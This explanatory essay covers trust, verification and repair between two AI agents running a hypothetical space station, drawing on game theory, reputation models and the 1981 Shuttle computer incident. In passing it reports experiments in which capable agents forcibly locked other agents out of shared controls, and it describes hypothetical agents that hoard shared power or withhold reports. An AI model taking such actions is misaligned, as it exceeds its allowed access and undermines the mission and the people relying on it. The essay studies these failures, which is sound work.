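# Trust, verification and trust repair between two AI systems on a shared mission

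## What trust between two AI systems means

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text to generate text) in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through tools its operators have provided, observes the result and plans again. When two agents share a job, each depends on what the other has done or reported and must decide how much of it to check. Research on trust between AI systems studies how agents decide this, what evidence they could use, and what happens after one agent fails to do what the other relied on it to do.

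Computer scientists began to formalise trust between programs in the 1990s, often with electronic markets in mind, but companies are only now beginning to need such trust. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, consulted companies and found that few yet connect agents to one another on purpose, with coding tools the main exception. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by the AI developer Anthropic, treats it as plausible that exchanges between agents will eventually outnumber those that involve people.

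### The station example

In a hypothetical example, two AI agents run a remote station with a small crew. One controls power and the other controls life support, and their shared mission is to keep the station working and the crew alive. Both run on copies of the same model, but different teams set them up and instruct them.

The power agent detects an intermittent fault in a battery bank. Its operators have told it to keep unconfirmed faults within the power team until an engineer has looked at them, because earlier false alarms led to needless shutdowns. It therefore leaves the fault out of its daily summary to the life-support agent. The life-support agent doesn't know about the instruction and schedules its air scrubbers as if the batteries were sound. Days later, it finds the fault in a maintenance log. Nobody has been harmed, but from then on it doubts every report the power agent sends.

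Both agents acted in good faith: each pursued the shared mission as it understood it, with no intent to deceive or exploit the other.

### The terms

To trust a partner is to rely on it without checking first, at some risk to oneself or the mission. The life-support agent trusted the power agent when it planned its scrubber schedule from the daily summary alone. Trust can therefore be measured by counting the checks that an agent could have made but did not, as Chen (2026) does in *Trust Between AI Agents*. Trustworthiness is how far the partner deserves that reliance, whatever others believe of it. The power agent's voltage readings can be accurate even when the life-support agent doubts them.

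Trust is calibrated when it matches the partner's actual reliability on the task at hand, so a calibrated life-support agent would keep using the voltage readings but check the fault information in the summaries more closely. How closely it should check also depends on the losses that checking and mistakes would cause. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) defines calibrated reliance as choosing whichever of relying, checking or helping has the lowest expected total loss, counting later losses and what the choice teaches about the partner. Checking even a good partner may be worthwhile when a mistake would be disastrous, while a poor partner may not be worth checking if no result could change the decision. In one of the paper's scenarios, testing a junior colleague's work adds a loss of 0.30 units and reduces the expected later loss by only 0.046, so it is better to skip the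 test even though it would provide real information.

Verification means getting evidence for a partner's claim, action or disposition that does not rest on the partner's word alone. For example, the life-support agent can verify the power agent's voltage reading by measuring the same voltage with its own meter, but not by asking the power agent whether it is sure.

A breach is an event that gives one system reason to rely less on the other. It may be an error, a broken promise, a concealment or a hostile act. The missing fault report was a breach by concealment, although the power agent was following an instruction and had no wish to mislead. Repair consists of the steps that restore justified reliance after a breach. At the station, the operators might withdraw the instruction and the power agent might hand over every report it had held back. The life-support agent would then have grounds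 to use the summaries in its planning again. An engineer could restore reliance more easily by deleting the life-support agent's memory of the episode, but that reliance would not be justified, because the summaries would still omit faults.

Some philosophers would object to applying any of this to machines. *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* describes two positions. One holds that artificial agents can only rely on each other, because trust needs a human relationship and interaction between programs is a matter of predictability. The other allows that trust may apply to autonomous agents too. The behavioural definition above avoids most of this disagreement. Under that definition, saying that an agent trusts, doubts or believes something describes a pattern in what it does, without implying any view about an inner life. Reid and colleagues also use words such as "plan"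 and "negotiate" to describe behaviour.

### Competence, honesty and shared aims

Trust in a partner is always trust for a particular purpose, and a partner can meet some of the grounds for it without meeting others. Research on trust among people, as Chu and Huang summarise it, distinguishes a partner's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity from the decision to depend on that partner. For two agents on one mission, the corresponding questions are whether the partner can do the job, whether it shares the other's aims, and whether it tells the truth, including when it hasn't been asked.

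A system can deserve trust on one of these counts and fail on another. A power agent with a badly placed sensor will sincerely report that a battery is healthy when it is about to fail. A power agent that puts battery life above crew comfort may truthfully announce that it is about to cut the heating. The agent in the station example is competent, since it found the fault, and it wants the mission to succeed. Its only failure was a lack of candour about one class of fact. Competence is a poor guide to the other counts. In conflicts that Anthropic staged between agents, its most capable models often locked the others out by force before reaching any agreement.

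The fullest account of how such grounds add up to a decision predates language models. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone worked at Italy's National Research Council, and Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, describe trust as the mental counterpart of delegation. An agent hands over part of its own plan, and its trust consists in the beliefs about the partner that make this seem sensible. They list seven. The partner is able to do the task; it is disposed to do it; relying on it is necessary, or at least better than going without; the goal will be reached; the partner has decided to act; it will persist; and it is confident of its own ability. (The book *Trust Theory* sets the account out at length.)

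From the strength of these beliefs they derive a degree of trust, on a scale from 0 to 1:

degree of trust = certainty of opportunity × certainty of ability × certainty that the partner will act

The last factor is the product of the certainty that the partner intends to act and the certainty that it will persist. "Opportunity" covers conditions outside the partner, such as working equipment. An invented example shows why separating the factors matters. Suppose the life-support agent is 95 percent sure that the power agent can recognise a fault and 95 percent sure that it will report one, but only 60 percent sure that the sensors will detect the fault. The product is about 0.54. If it is instead 95 percent sure of the sensors and only 60 percent sure that the power agent will report a fault, the product is the same. New sensors would fix the first problem but not the second, which requires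 a change in what the power agent intends or in what its operators tell it to do.

The economist Oliver Williamson held that the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that he would be right to drop the word if trust were only a subjective probability. Their main argument against him is that a probability alone doesn't show which information is relevant to it or how anyone might raise it. They add that the probability doesn't settle the decision either. An agent may refuse to delegate because the worst outcome is intolerable, however unlikely, and two agents with the same estimate may choose differently.

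They also reject the common practice in game theory of looking for trust only where the partner stands to gain by defecting. They argue that any joint plan involves trust, because each side's success depends on what the other does. The station is an example, since neither agent has anything to gain from the other's failure but each can still ruin the other's work.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula treats the separate certainties as independent, which fits the station badly. Most of what the life-support agent knows about its partner's ability and the state of the equipment comes from that partner's reports. Once it suspects that reports go missing, its evidence for the other factors weakens too. A single lapse in candour can therefore lower trust in everything at once, so the life-support agent's doubt about every report is partly reasonable, though too broad.

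### How two histories come apart

The life-support agent might have interpreted the omission differently with the information its partner had. Two systems have divergent histories when differences in training, updates, instructions, memory or observations have left them with different beliefs or habits.

Training is the most obvious reason two AI systems differ, because models from different developers have learned from different material and an update can create differences between systems that began alike. An update may affect performance in only one domain. Chu and Huang describe an agent that assigns a partner three jobs, the first and third in one domain and the second in another. After the first job, a software change alters the partner's performance in the first domain only. The agent has to judge how well the first result still predicts performance in that domain, and the result of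 the second job is irrelevant. Similarly, if the station's engineers updated the power agent's fault detection, a run of good load forecasts would not show how well it now detects faults.

Two AI systems may have different instructions because they act for different principals, meaning the people or organisations they represent. Conflicting instructions are enough to set otherwise identical agents at odds. When Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, each copy took the others' work for deliberate obstruction. Principals also commonly tell their agents to keep some information private. Reid and colleagues point out that agents from different organisations must share enough to coordinate, and that the channels they use for this also leak what their principals want private. Many real agents would keep a secret less well than the power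 agent did, because agents told to withhold something routinely give it away, for instance by justifying a decision in terms that reveal the confidential reason for it.

Two agents with separate memories can gradually build up different records of the same project. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes one such set-up, the AI Village, a long-running public experiment by the research group AI Digest in which agents pursue a shared goal using memory files, individual computers and a group chat.

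Agents that have observed different things often fail to resolve those differences, even though they can talk to each other. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts that all four agents held favoured the wrong option, while each decisive fact was held by only one agent. After discussion, groups running the Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with between 17 and 36 percent for groups running the other models. A single agent holding all the facts was right nearly every time.

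### Copies of one model

The station's two agents are copies of one model, so they can predict each other up to a point. A model responds to its context, which is the text it has at a given moment, such as instructions, conversation, documents and notes from earlier work. Anthropic observes that agents differ only in their model, their context and the surrounding software, and that they behave strikingly alike when these are the same. In one trial, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code.

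The uniformity disappears when the contexts differ. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked several models the same questions before and after a task, with only the accumulated text changing in between. After ten rounds of debate with another model over moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted by 54.7 percent and its choices of action by 40.6 percent. Reading alone also shifted Grok 4's beliefs on political questions, by 27.2 percent after long texts from the opposing side. The shifts were smaller when the models looked for material themselves, as little as 1.7 percent in GPT-5's stated beliefs. The study tested 2025 models on contested opinions, and an agent's belief about a battery may well be harder to change than its view of gun control.

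Memory has a comparable effect on behaviour. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which fifty agents interacted freely and researchers then transplanted memories between them. Across twenty pairs, the transplant moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60 percent of the way toward the donor's. Transplanting the donor's persona, the written character an agent plays, moved it slightly less. The two effects are hard to separate completely because each memory came from an agent playing a particular persona. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) summarises findings by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, who started with identical agents and report that conversation within the group was enough to make them differ in behaviour and personality.

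So the life-support agent cannot predict what its partner will do by asking what it would do itself, because it has never seen the instruction about unconfirmed faults. With that instruction in its own context, it would quite likely have kept quiet too.

### What should the two rely on now?

The two agents still have to run the station together. The life-support agent needs some basis for acting on the power agent's next report, and the power agent needs some way to have a true report believed. There are four competing views on how to meet these needs.

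One view is that each agent should judge the other by its record, relying on it more after each report that proves right and less after each one that is wrong or missing. A second is that each agent should rely on what it can verify for itself. This covers the other's claims and actions and, through attestation (a signed statement by hardware or an independent service about which program ran or what it did), the system that produced them. A third view emphasizes rules and third parties, including duties to disclose, logs that neither agent can alter, and someone with the authority to settle disputes. A fourth is that the agents should stay wary, even when a partner's record looks good, and arrange their work so that no false or missing report can do great damage.

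## Why mistrust is dangerous when neither system means harm

Two systems can share a goal, know how to reach it and still fail to cooperate. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, has a simple model of this failure.

### The assurance game

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to catch a rabbit, the rest get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies the story to states that would all prefer peace. Each hunter prefers his share of the stag to a rabbit, but he will stay only if he expects the others to stay. He may doubt that they will, because another hunter may misunderstand the plan, chase a rabbit on impulse, or fear that someone else is unreliable.

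Suppose the station's two agents have to replace the faulty battery bank. The power agent must disconnect the bank for one hour while the life-support agent runs its scrubbers at half speed, and each must commit before seeing what the other has done. An agent that does its part is relying on its partner, and an agent that leaves its settings alone is hedging. The scores below are invented, and each agent's score counts only the equipment it looks after.

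| | Partner relies | Partner hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Agent relies | 10 | −30 |
| Agent hedges | 2 | 2 |

An agent that does its part alone scores minus 30, because it drains its emergency reserve of power or oxygen while the old bank stays in place. Hedging scores 2 whether or not the other agent does its part.

If the partner relies with probability p, relying has an expected score of 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30, and hedging always scores 2. An agent should therefore rely only if 40p − 30 ≥ 2, which means p is at least 0.8. An agent that puts p at 0.75 should hedge, even though it wants the repair and thinks its partner will probably cooperate.

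The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both agents rely and one in which both hedge. In either case, an agent that changed its choice alone would do worse. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by defecting against a partner who cooperates. At the station, an agent that hedges while its partner relies earns 8 points less than if it had relied, so neither has a motive to exploit the other. Only mistrust can keep them from the better outcome, in which both rely.

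The threshold rises with the loss from relying alone. With a loss of 6 instead of 30 it would be 0.5, and with a loss of 100 it would be about 0.93. Jervis considers fear of this loss the strongest force behind the problem. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Enlarging the oxygen reserve may therefore be an easier way to get two wary agents to cooperate than changing what either believes about the other.

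### Doubt about the other's doubt

The probability that a partner will rely on you depends partly on what the partner believes. Call the life-support agent A and the power agent B. A estimates a 0.9 probability that B is willing to do its part. If B is willing, A estimates a 0.85 probability that B is confident enough in A to go ahead, since B may have noticed that A now questions its reports. A's estimate of the probability that B will rely on it is therefore 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. At that probability, relying on B has an expected score of 0.6, compared with 2 for hedging, so A hedges.

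Either doubt alone would have left A above the threshold. If B was willing and confident, B disconnects the bank by itself, loses 30, and then has a real failure by A as a reason to mistrust it. If B worked through the same calculation and expected A to hedge, B hedges too. A takes this as confirmation of its low estimate, although both agents were willing to do the repair.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish three causes of conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about the other side's preferences or capabilities, misperception is imperfect observation of what the other side did, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the other side believes. A's figure of 0.9 reflects mistrust and its figure of 0.85 reflects misunderstanding. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* describes the same two worries. A player who is not hostile may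 be unable to rule out that the opponent is hostile, or that the opponent thinks the player is.

A may have no way to learn more about B's willingness, but it has some control over how it appears to B. If A could raise 0.85 to 0.9 by announcing its plan in advance, the product would be 0.81 and relying on B would make sense. A clumsy announcement could lower the figure instead. Jervis points out that a hunter who voices his suspicions makes the others more likely to expect him to leave, and so more likely to leave themselves.

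He also recommends breaking one large transaction into a series of small ones. Suppose the battery bank consists of ten modules and the agents replace them one at a time, with every score a tenth as large. The threshold for each module is still 0.8. But if A relies on B when its estimate is 0.765, it scores on average only 0.14 points less than if it hedges, instead of 1.4. A success also gives A grounds to raise its estimate before the next module, and B can learn about A in the same way.

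### How precautions become threats

In the assurance game, an agent that hedges only withholds cooperation from its partner, but real precautions often threaten the partner as well. Jervis uses the term security dilemma for a situation in which much of what a state does to protect itself leaves other states less safe. Britain, for instance, needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended.

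Mistrust spirals when each side answers the other's precautions with its own. After it finds the missing fault report, the life-support agent might start charging its private backup cells from the shared supply every night. The power agent sees an unexplained drain on batteries it knows are weak, so it caps the supply. The life-support agent takes the cap as further evidence that its partner won't provide power when the crew needs it, so it charges its cells faster during the hours when the cap doesn't apply. Each agent believes its own steps protect the crew, but together they weaken the station's batteries.

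Jervis argues that the dilemma is worse for decision makers who don't understand it. A state that thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious will conclude that anyone who objects to its weapons must be planning an attack. He quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that a nation claiming to be the treaty's target was showing a guilty conscience. An agent makes the same mistake if it treats its partner's complaint about extra checks as a sign that the partner has something to hide.

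People who understand the dilemma can mistake an aggressor for someone who is only afraid. British leaders who believed that mutual fear had caused the First World War tended to treat Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, and Jervis thinks their policy helped to destroy Europe.

In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's models, some states want only security and others want to expand, and trust is the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Kydd showed that two security-seeking states can spiral into conflict even when both reason sensibly from what they see, if each gives some weight to the other being expansionist. He also concluded that most spirals probably don't arise between two security-seeking states, so a spiral doesn't prove that both sides meant well.

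Whether a spiral ends may depend on who can see the original mistake. In the repeated version of the dilemma that Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) analyse, public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation, but private ones can trap both sides in conflict. If both station agents can see that a message was garbled, they can allow for it, but if the life-support agent privately misreads a reply as a refusal, the power agent doesn't know there is anything to correct. With limited memory, conflict instead comes and goes in cycles.

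### A small chance of a hostile partner

In Kydd's 1997 model, the danger from mistrust fades once hostile partners are rare enough, because a security-seeking state then has no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström reached a bleaker result in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) by letting states differ by degrees instead of dividing them into two kinds.

In their game, two states decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both score 0. Building has a cost c, which differs between states, and each state knows only its own. A state that builds alone gains a small advantage μ, and a state that refrains while the other builds suffers a loss d, which is larger than any possible c. Most states have a cost above μ, so they prefer that neither builds. Hostile states, whose cost is below μ, build whatever they expect the other to do.

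A state that expects the other to build with probability p will build if

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd

In an invented example, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with μ = 0.01 and d = 2, so one state in a hundred is hostile. Once the others account for that, building also makes sense for those with costs up to about 0.03, so 3 percent build. If 3 percent will build, then 7 percent should, and the same reasoning raises the figure to 15, 31 and 62 percent and then to everyone. Both states are certain to arm, although each thinks the other is very unlikely to be hostile.

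This happens only under certain conditions. The central one, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, is that F(c) × d must be at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the proportion of states with a cost of c or less. In other words, every group that arms must frighten a further group into arming. The condition fails when too few states have low costs. If F(c) is c² instead of c, with the other numbers unchanged, the process stops almost at once and only about one state in 10,000 arms.

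Distrust must also be mutual. If everyone knows one side's preferences, the fear cannot spread, so opening a single agent to inspection could in principle protect both. There must be enough uncertainty too, because when each side's cost almost certainly lies close to a known value, the multiplier condition fails and peace is again possible.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that the two states' costs are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. But correlation doesn't necessarily help. They cite work by Carlsson and van Damme on players who observe the same payoffs with a little noise, so their information is closely related. Under certain conditions, each player takes the "risk dominant" action. In a symmetric game like the station's, this is the better choice against a partner equally likely to take either action. At the station, relying on such a partner has an expected score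 of −10 and hedging scores 2, so both agents would hedge.

The result shows that a low risk does not by itself guarantee that two agents will avoid conflict. It does not show that two AI agents will come into conflict over a one-in-a-hundred risk, because nobody has measured how the losses from hedging are distributed among AI agents.

Talking can stop the process. Baliga and Sjöström let each state send a message before it chooses, either conciliatory or aggressive, at no cost and with no obligation to keep to it. One might expect every state to send whichever message is more likely to keep the other from arming. Yet they construct an equilibrium in which the messages carry information:

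- Peaceable states send the conciliatory message and mean it. The most aggressive states send it too, to keep their opponents unarmed.
- Fairly aggressive states send the aggressive message. They care most about matching the other's choice, and this message lets them know what will happen. Neither side builds after two aggressive messages, and both build after one of each.
- After two conciliatory messages, the peaceable states refrain from building and the most aggressive ones build.

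Two conciliatory messages show that neither side belongs to the fairly aggressive group, through which fear would otherwise spread from the hostile few to everyone else. If hostile states are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero. Occasionally a peaceable state trusts a hostile one and suffers the full loss. The messages also work only if both sides take them seriously, and everyone ignoring them is an equilibrium too.

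Messages that take little effort to send should work even better at the station. Aumann had argued that promises are hard to believe in a stag hunt because each player wants the other to cooperate, whatever he plans to do himself. In the station's version, an agent that hedges scores 2 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by a false promise. Where a hostile partner would gain by one, reassurance may have to involve a real sacrifice to be credible. According to Baliga and Sjöström, however, talk does not help when the danger comes from false alarms in an imperfect warning system rather than from doubts about motives, or when striking first brings a large advantage.

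### Messages that may not arrive

Communication also depends on the channel. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse the coordinated attack problem, which they credit to Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

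General A sends a messenger to General B to propose an attack at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and if it didn't, A will stay in camp. So B needs A to confirm receiving it, and then A doesn't know whether that second confirmation arrived.

No number of messengers solves this. Suppose a plan guaranteed a joint attack after a fixed number of messages. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he must attack either way, and the other general must then attack even without receiving it. The last message was therefore unnecessary. The same argument applies to the message before it, and so on, until the generals are attacking together without communicating at all.

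The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses illustrate the difference with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. If two are muddy, each can see a muddy child but doesn't know that the other can too. Their father announces to the whole group that at least one child is muddy, then asks whether any of them know that they are muddy themselves. Neither muddy child can answer the first time, and from this both can work out that they are muddy. They could not have done so without the announcement, even though each already knew the fact he announced. Telling each child privately would not have helped. Messengers fall short in a similar way, because each one who gets through adds only one more level of "A knows that B knows", and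 common knowledge needs all the levels. Halpern and Moses prove that it is unattainable whenever communication is not guaranteed.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that having many levels of mutual knowledge may be no better than having few. The result also applies to the battery repair. Suppose the repair is safe on only half of all days, and only the power agent can tell which. On a safe day, its software automatically sends a message to the life-support agent, whose software automatically confirms it. Each side's software then keeps confirming the other's last confirmation until the channel loses a message, which happens to one in twenty. On an unsafe day, no message is sent and both agents should hedge.

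If the life-support agent has received nothing, the day is probably unsafe and it hedges. If the power agent has received no confirmation on a safe day, the channel lost either its message or the reply. A lost message is slightly more likely, at 51 percent, because a reply can go missing only if the message arrived. The power agent can therefore put the chance that its partner relies at no more than 49 percent, well below 0.8, and it hedges. A life-support agent that received the first message and nothing afterwards faces the same odds about its own reply. It knows that the power agent hedges without that reply, so it hedges too. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so the agents would leave the bank in place even after a hundred. Even if the channel lost only one message in a million, the agent whose last message went unanswered would still think it slightly more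 likely than not that its partner never received it.

*Faulty Communication* finds that the paradox also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players. Yet computers coordinate over unreliable networks all the time.

They can do so because most tasks need much less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses give the example of a sender that keeps a copy of each packet until it receives an acknowledgement. The sender has to know that the packet arrived, but the receiver doesn't have to know that the sender knows. Other tasks require only that both sides act eventually, or within a fixed time of each other. These need weaker forms of shared knowledge, which are often attainable. And when several processors base everything they know on one common memory, they have all the levels of shared knowledge at once. A log that both station agents are certain to read could have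 the same effect.

Designers can also accept a small risk of failure. If the power agent sends a single message and the software returns no confirmation, the power agent can be 95 percent sure that the message arrived. This is above the 0.8 threshold, so it relies on its partner, and the life-support agent does the same whenever it gets the message. The repair succeeds on 19 safe days out of 20. The endless confirmations caused the earlier failure because each agent's choice depended on a further message that might be missing. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. With the station's scores, an agent that hears from the mediator can rely on its partner if the channel loses no more than one message in five.

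People rarely follow such chains of reasoning to the end, which probably helps them coordinate. A system that reasons further about its partner's beliefs is not necessarily easier to work with.

### Four routes to harm at the station

One danger is that mistrust leads the agents to withhold information. The power agent learns that its partner reacts to every report of a possible fault by hedging, so it reports only what it is sure of. The life-support agent stops announcing when it will charge its backup cells, because announcements led to caps on its supply. The power agent then has a record of voltage dips that it cannot explain, and the life-support agent has a charging schedule that would explain them. Halpern and Moses would say that the pair has distributed knowledge of the cause, meaning that someone who combined what the two agents know could work it out, but neither agent can do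 so alone. Each new gap in what one agent reports also gives the other a reason to share less.

Duplicated checks do harm by causing delay, even when each check is sensible by itself. Suppose a leak leaves 20 minutes to close a valve and reroute power. The life-support agent takes 12 minutes to confirm the power agent's readings before it closes the valve, and the power agent then takes 12 minutes to confirm that the valve is closed. Either check alone would fit within the 20 minutes, but together they take 24.

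Agents that don't believe each other's reports can also take contradictory actions. For example, the power agent announces that it will disconnect battery bank one for maintenance and that bank two is sound. The life-support agent no longer believes fault reports, so it moves its scrubbers from bank two to bank one as a precaution. The power agent disconnects bank one at the announced time, and the scrubbers that clean the crew's air stop. They would have kept running if the life-support agent had believed the report or had never received it.

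Mistrust is most dangerous when it leads to pre-emptive lockout, in which one agent removes the other's access to shared controls because it fears the other is about to do the same. This can happen even if neither wants sole control, as long as each would rather hold the controls than lose them and whoever acts first keeps them. Baliga and Sjöström recount that Jervis explained the outbreak of war in 1914 this way. Each continental power believed that striking first would bring a major military advantage, so even a country satisfied with the status quo would have felt great pressure to attack. Agents in Anthropic's shared-codebase experiment also locked one another out. Talk has little effect when striking first brings an advantage, so the equipment has to be designed to remove that advantage. If a lockout took an hour to take effect and either agent could cancel it, neither would gain by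 acting first, and an agent that suspected its partner could safely wait to see what it did.

### The first Space Shuttle launch attempt

On April 10, 1981, NASA called off the first launch of the Space Shuttle because one of its computer systems rejected data from another. Garman (1981), who was deputy chief of the division responsible for spacecraft software at NASA's Johnson Space Center, describes the incident in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*. The arrangement resembles the station's in that two systems shared a mission but had different histories and a rule about when to stop relying on the partner, although the Shuttle's programs followed fixed rules and held no beliefs about each other.

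Four of the Shuttle's five main computers ran identical copies of IBM's primary flight software. This protected the crew against broken hardware, but a single software error could have disabled all four at once. The fifth computer therefore ran a backup program that Rockwell had written from the same requirements. The backup stayed ready by monitoring the data that the primary computers fetched from the sensors. To prevent a failing primary system from corrupting the backup, the designers made it stop monitoring any data line on which it detected a fetch at an unexpected time.

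The backup software gave each process a fixed time slot, while the primary software always ran the most important task first and let the others wait. IBM had to make the primary software behave as if it kept to a fixed schedule so that the backup could follow it, but IBM had not converted every process.

About 20 minutes before the planned launch, the crew and technicians switched on the backup, and it would not synchronise with the primary system. Everyone wrongly blamed the backup, because the primary software had seemed to run perfectly for almost 30 hours. No one suspected the primary until IBM began to examine the contents of its computers' memory about an hour later. A few of the primary system's processes were fetching data one cycle earlier than the rest, and the backup had treated those fetches as noise, as its designers intended. The processes that seemed early were in fact on time,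 and the rest of the primary system was running one cycle late.

By early afternoon the experts NASA had gathered in one room understood most of this. They still did not know how the error had started, but they knew that it was rare, that it could not appear in flight if it was absent at start-up, that they could test for it, and that restarting the computers would probably clear it. They could not restart them with a fuelled vehicle on the pad, so they waited until Friday night. The restart worked, and NASA committed to a Sunday launch.

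An IBM analyst worked out the rest about eight hours after the Shuttle lifted off. Two years earlier, programmers had added a routine containing a short delay, and about a year later they lengthened the delay to solve an unrelated problem. The longer delay created a 1-in-67 chance that the first computer to start would calculate the time incorrectly. The error had apparently shown up in a laboratory about four months before the flight, but nobody there had traced it.

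The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on April 10th* records that the caution delayed the launch by two days. In a narrow sense, the delay achieved nothing. Garman is certain that the error did not endanger the flight, and it would have done no harm if there had been no backup to reject the data. The backup also made the whole system more complex, and Garman reports that people on the project still argued over whether it had made the Shuttle more reliable.

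Even so, the caution was defensible given what anyone could have known that morning. The backup could not tell a harmless timing error from the first sign of a failing primary system, and a rule that allowed this error might also have allowed a dangerous one. The crew also had little else to fall back on. Chevers's *The Backup Flight System* recounts that NASA added the backup after a review panel judged it an unnecessary risk to fly the first mission without one. The panel was concerned about the complexity of the scheme that kept the primary computers in step, and about the lack of direct manual control. Even a small chance of a real fault justifies stopping when the potential loss is so much greater than the delay. If losing the vehicle and its crew is more than a thousand times as bad as losing two days, a two-day delay that would prevent the loss is worth it at a risk of one in a thousand.

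## The case for relying on a partner's record

Supporters of relying on a partner's record argue that past conduct is the best guide two agents have to each other, and that expecting to deal with each other again gives both a reason to behave well. A system that judged its partner this way would weigh one failure against the rest of the record. The Space Shuttle's backup computer, by contrast, stopped monitoring a data line after one mistimed fetch, no matter how many earlier fetches had come on time.

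### Why a record is hard to fake

A system can promise to report every fault even if it cannot detect faults, but a year of accurate reports is much harder to produce. If the system lacks the ability, faults that it missed will keep turning up. If it has the ability but its aims differ from its partner's, it must give up whatever it could have gained in each report by misleading its partner. A system can also judge its partner's record without access to the partner's code or instructions, which the developer may refuse to share.

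The argument from further dealings rests on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate score 3 each and two who defect score 1 each. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet only once will both defect.

Suppose that each round has a probability w of leading to another, and that once a player defects, its partner never cooperates again. Defecting gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w), so cooperating scores at least as well as defecting whenever w is at least one half. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this effect the shadow of the future.

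Game theorists, including Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, have proved much more general results of this sort, called the "folk theorems". Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber note in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that the theorems show patient players can sustain cooperation, but not that they will. Two players who always defect also have no reason to change.

Computer scientists took up the idea for online markets, where strangers have little other information about each other. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, point out that a cheated buyer often cannot tell which country's courts have jurisdiction, and that a lawsuit may cost more than the purchase. They propose a way to estimate a seller's future conduct from its past conduct.

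### Scoring a record

Their model starts from a uniform prior, which means that before any dealings every level of reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the belief about the partner's reliability follows a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that grows narrower as evidence accumulates. Its average is

expected reliability = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

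A stranger therefore scores 0.5, and a partner with seven successes and one failure scores 8/10, or 0.8. Solving the formula for s gives the number of successes a partner needs to reach a given estimate.

| Estimate to reach | With no failures | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 37 | 56 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 197 | 296 |

If the target is t, a partner needs t/(1 − t) further successes to offset each failure. That is 4 successes at a target of 0.8, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. The station's battery repair required an estimate of 0.8, which a partner with no record would reach after three successes. That may seem too few. The estimate is an average and doesn't show how little evidence it is based on. Even after 18 successes and no failures, there is a 5 percent chance that the partner's true reliability is below about 0.85.

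The model works best with a separate count for each kind of task. Suppose the power agent has sent 200 voltage readings, all accurate, and has reported six of the eight battery faults that the life-support agent eventually learned about. The life-support agent's estimate of the power agent's reliability is then 0.995 for readings and 0.7 for fault reports, so it can doubt the fault reports and still trust the readings. Jøsang and Ismail also let a single interaction count partly as a success and partly as a failure, which would suit a fault report that was accurate but a day late.

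### Letting old evidence fade

The formula gives an outcome from last year the same weight as one from this morning, although the partner may have changed since. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor r, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the agent multiplies its old counts by r.

*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) works through an example with a decay factor of r = 0.5. After five successes, the plain formula gives an estimate of 0.86, and the version with forgetting gives 0.75. One failure then lowers the plain estimate to 0.75 and the other to just under 0.5. An agent that uses forgetting therefore notices sooner when its partner has really changed, but if the failure was a fluke, it has discounted most of a good record.

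Forgetting also helps a partner that has improved. Suppose the power agent missed ten faults in a row before engineers replaced a bad sensor, and has missed none since. Without forgetting, the agent needs 43 successes to reach 0.8, but with r = 0.9 it needs only 16.

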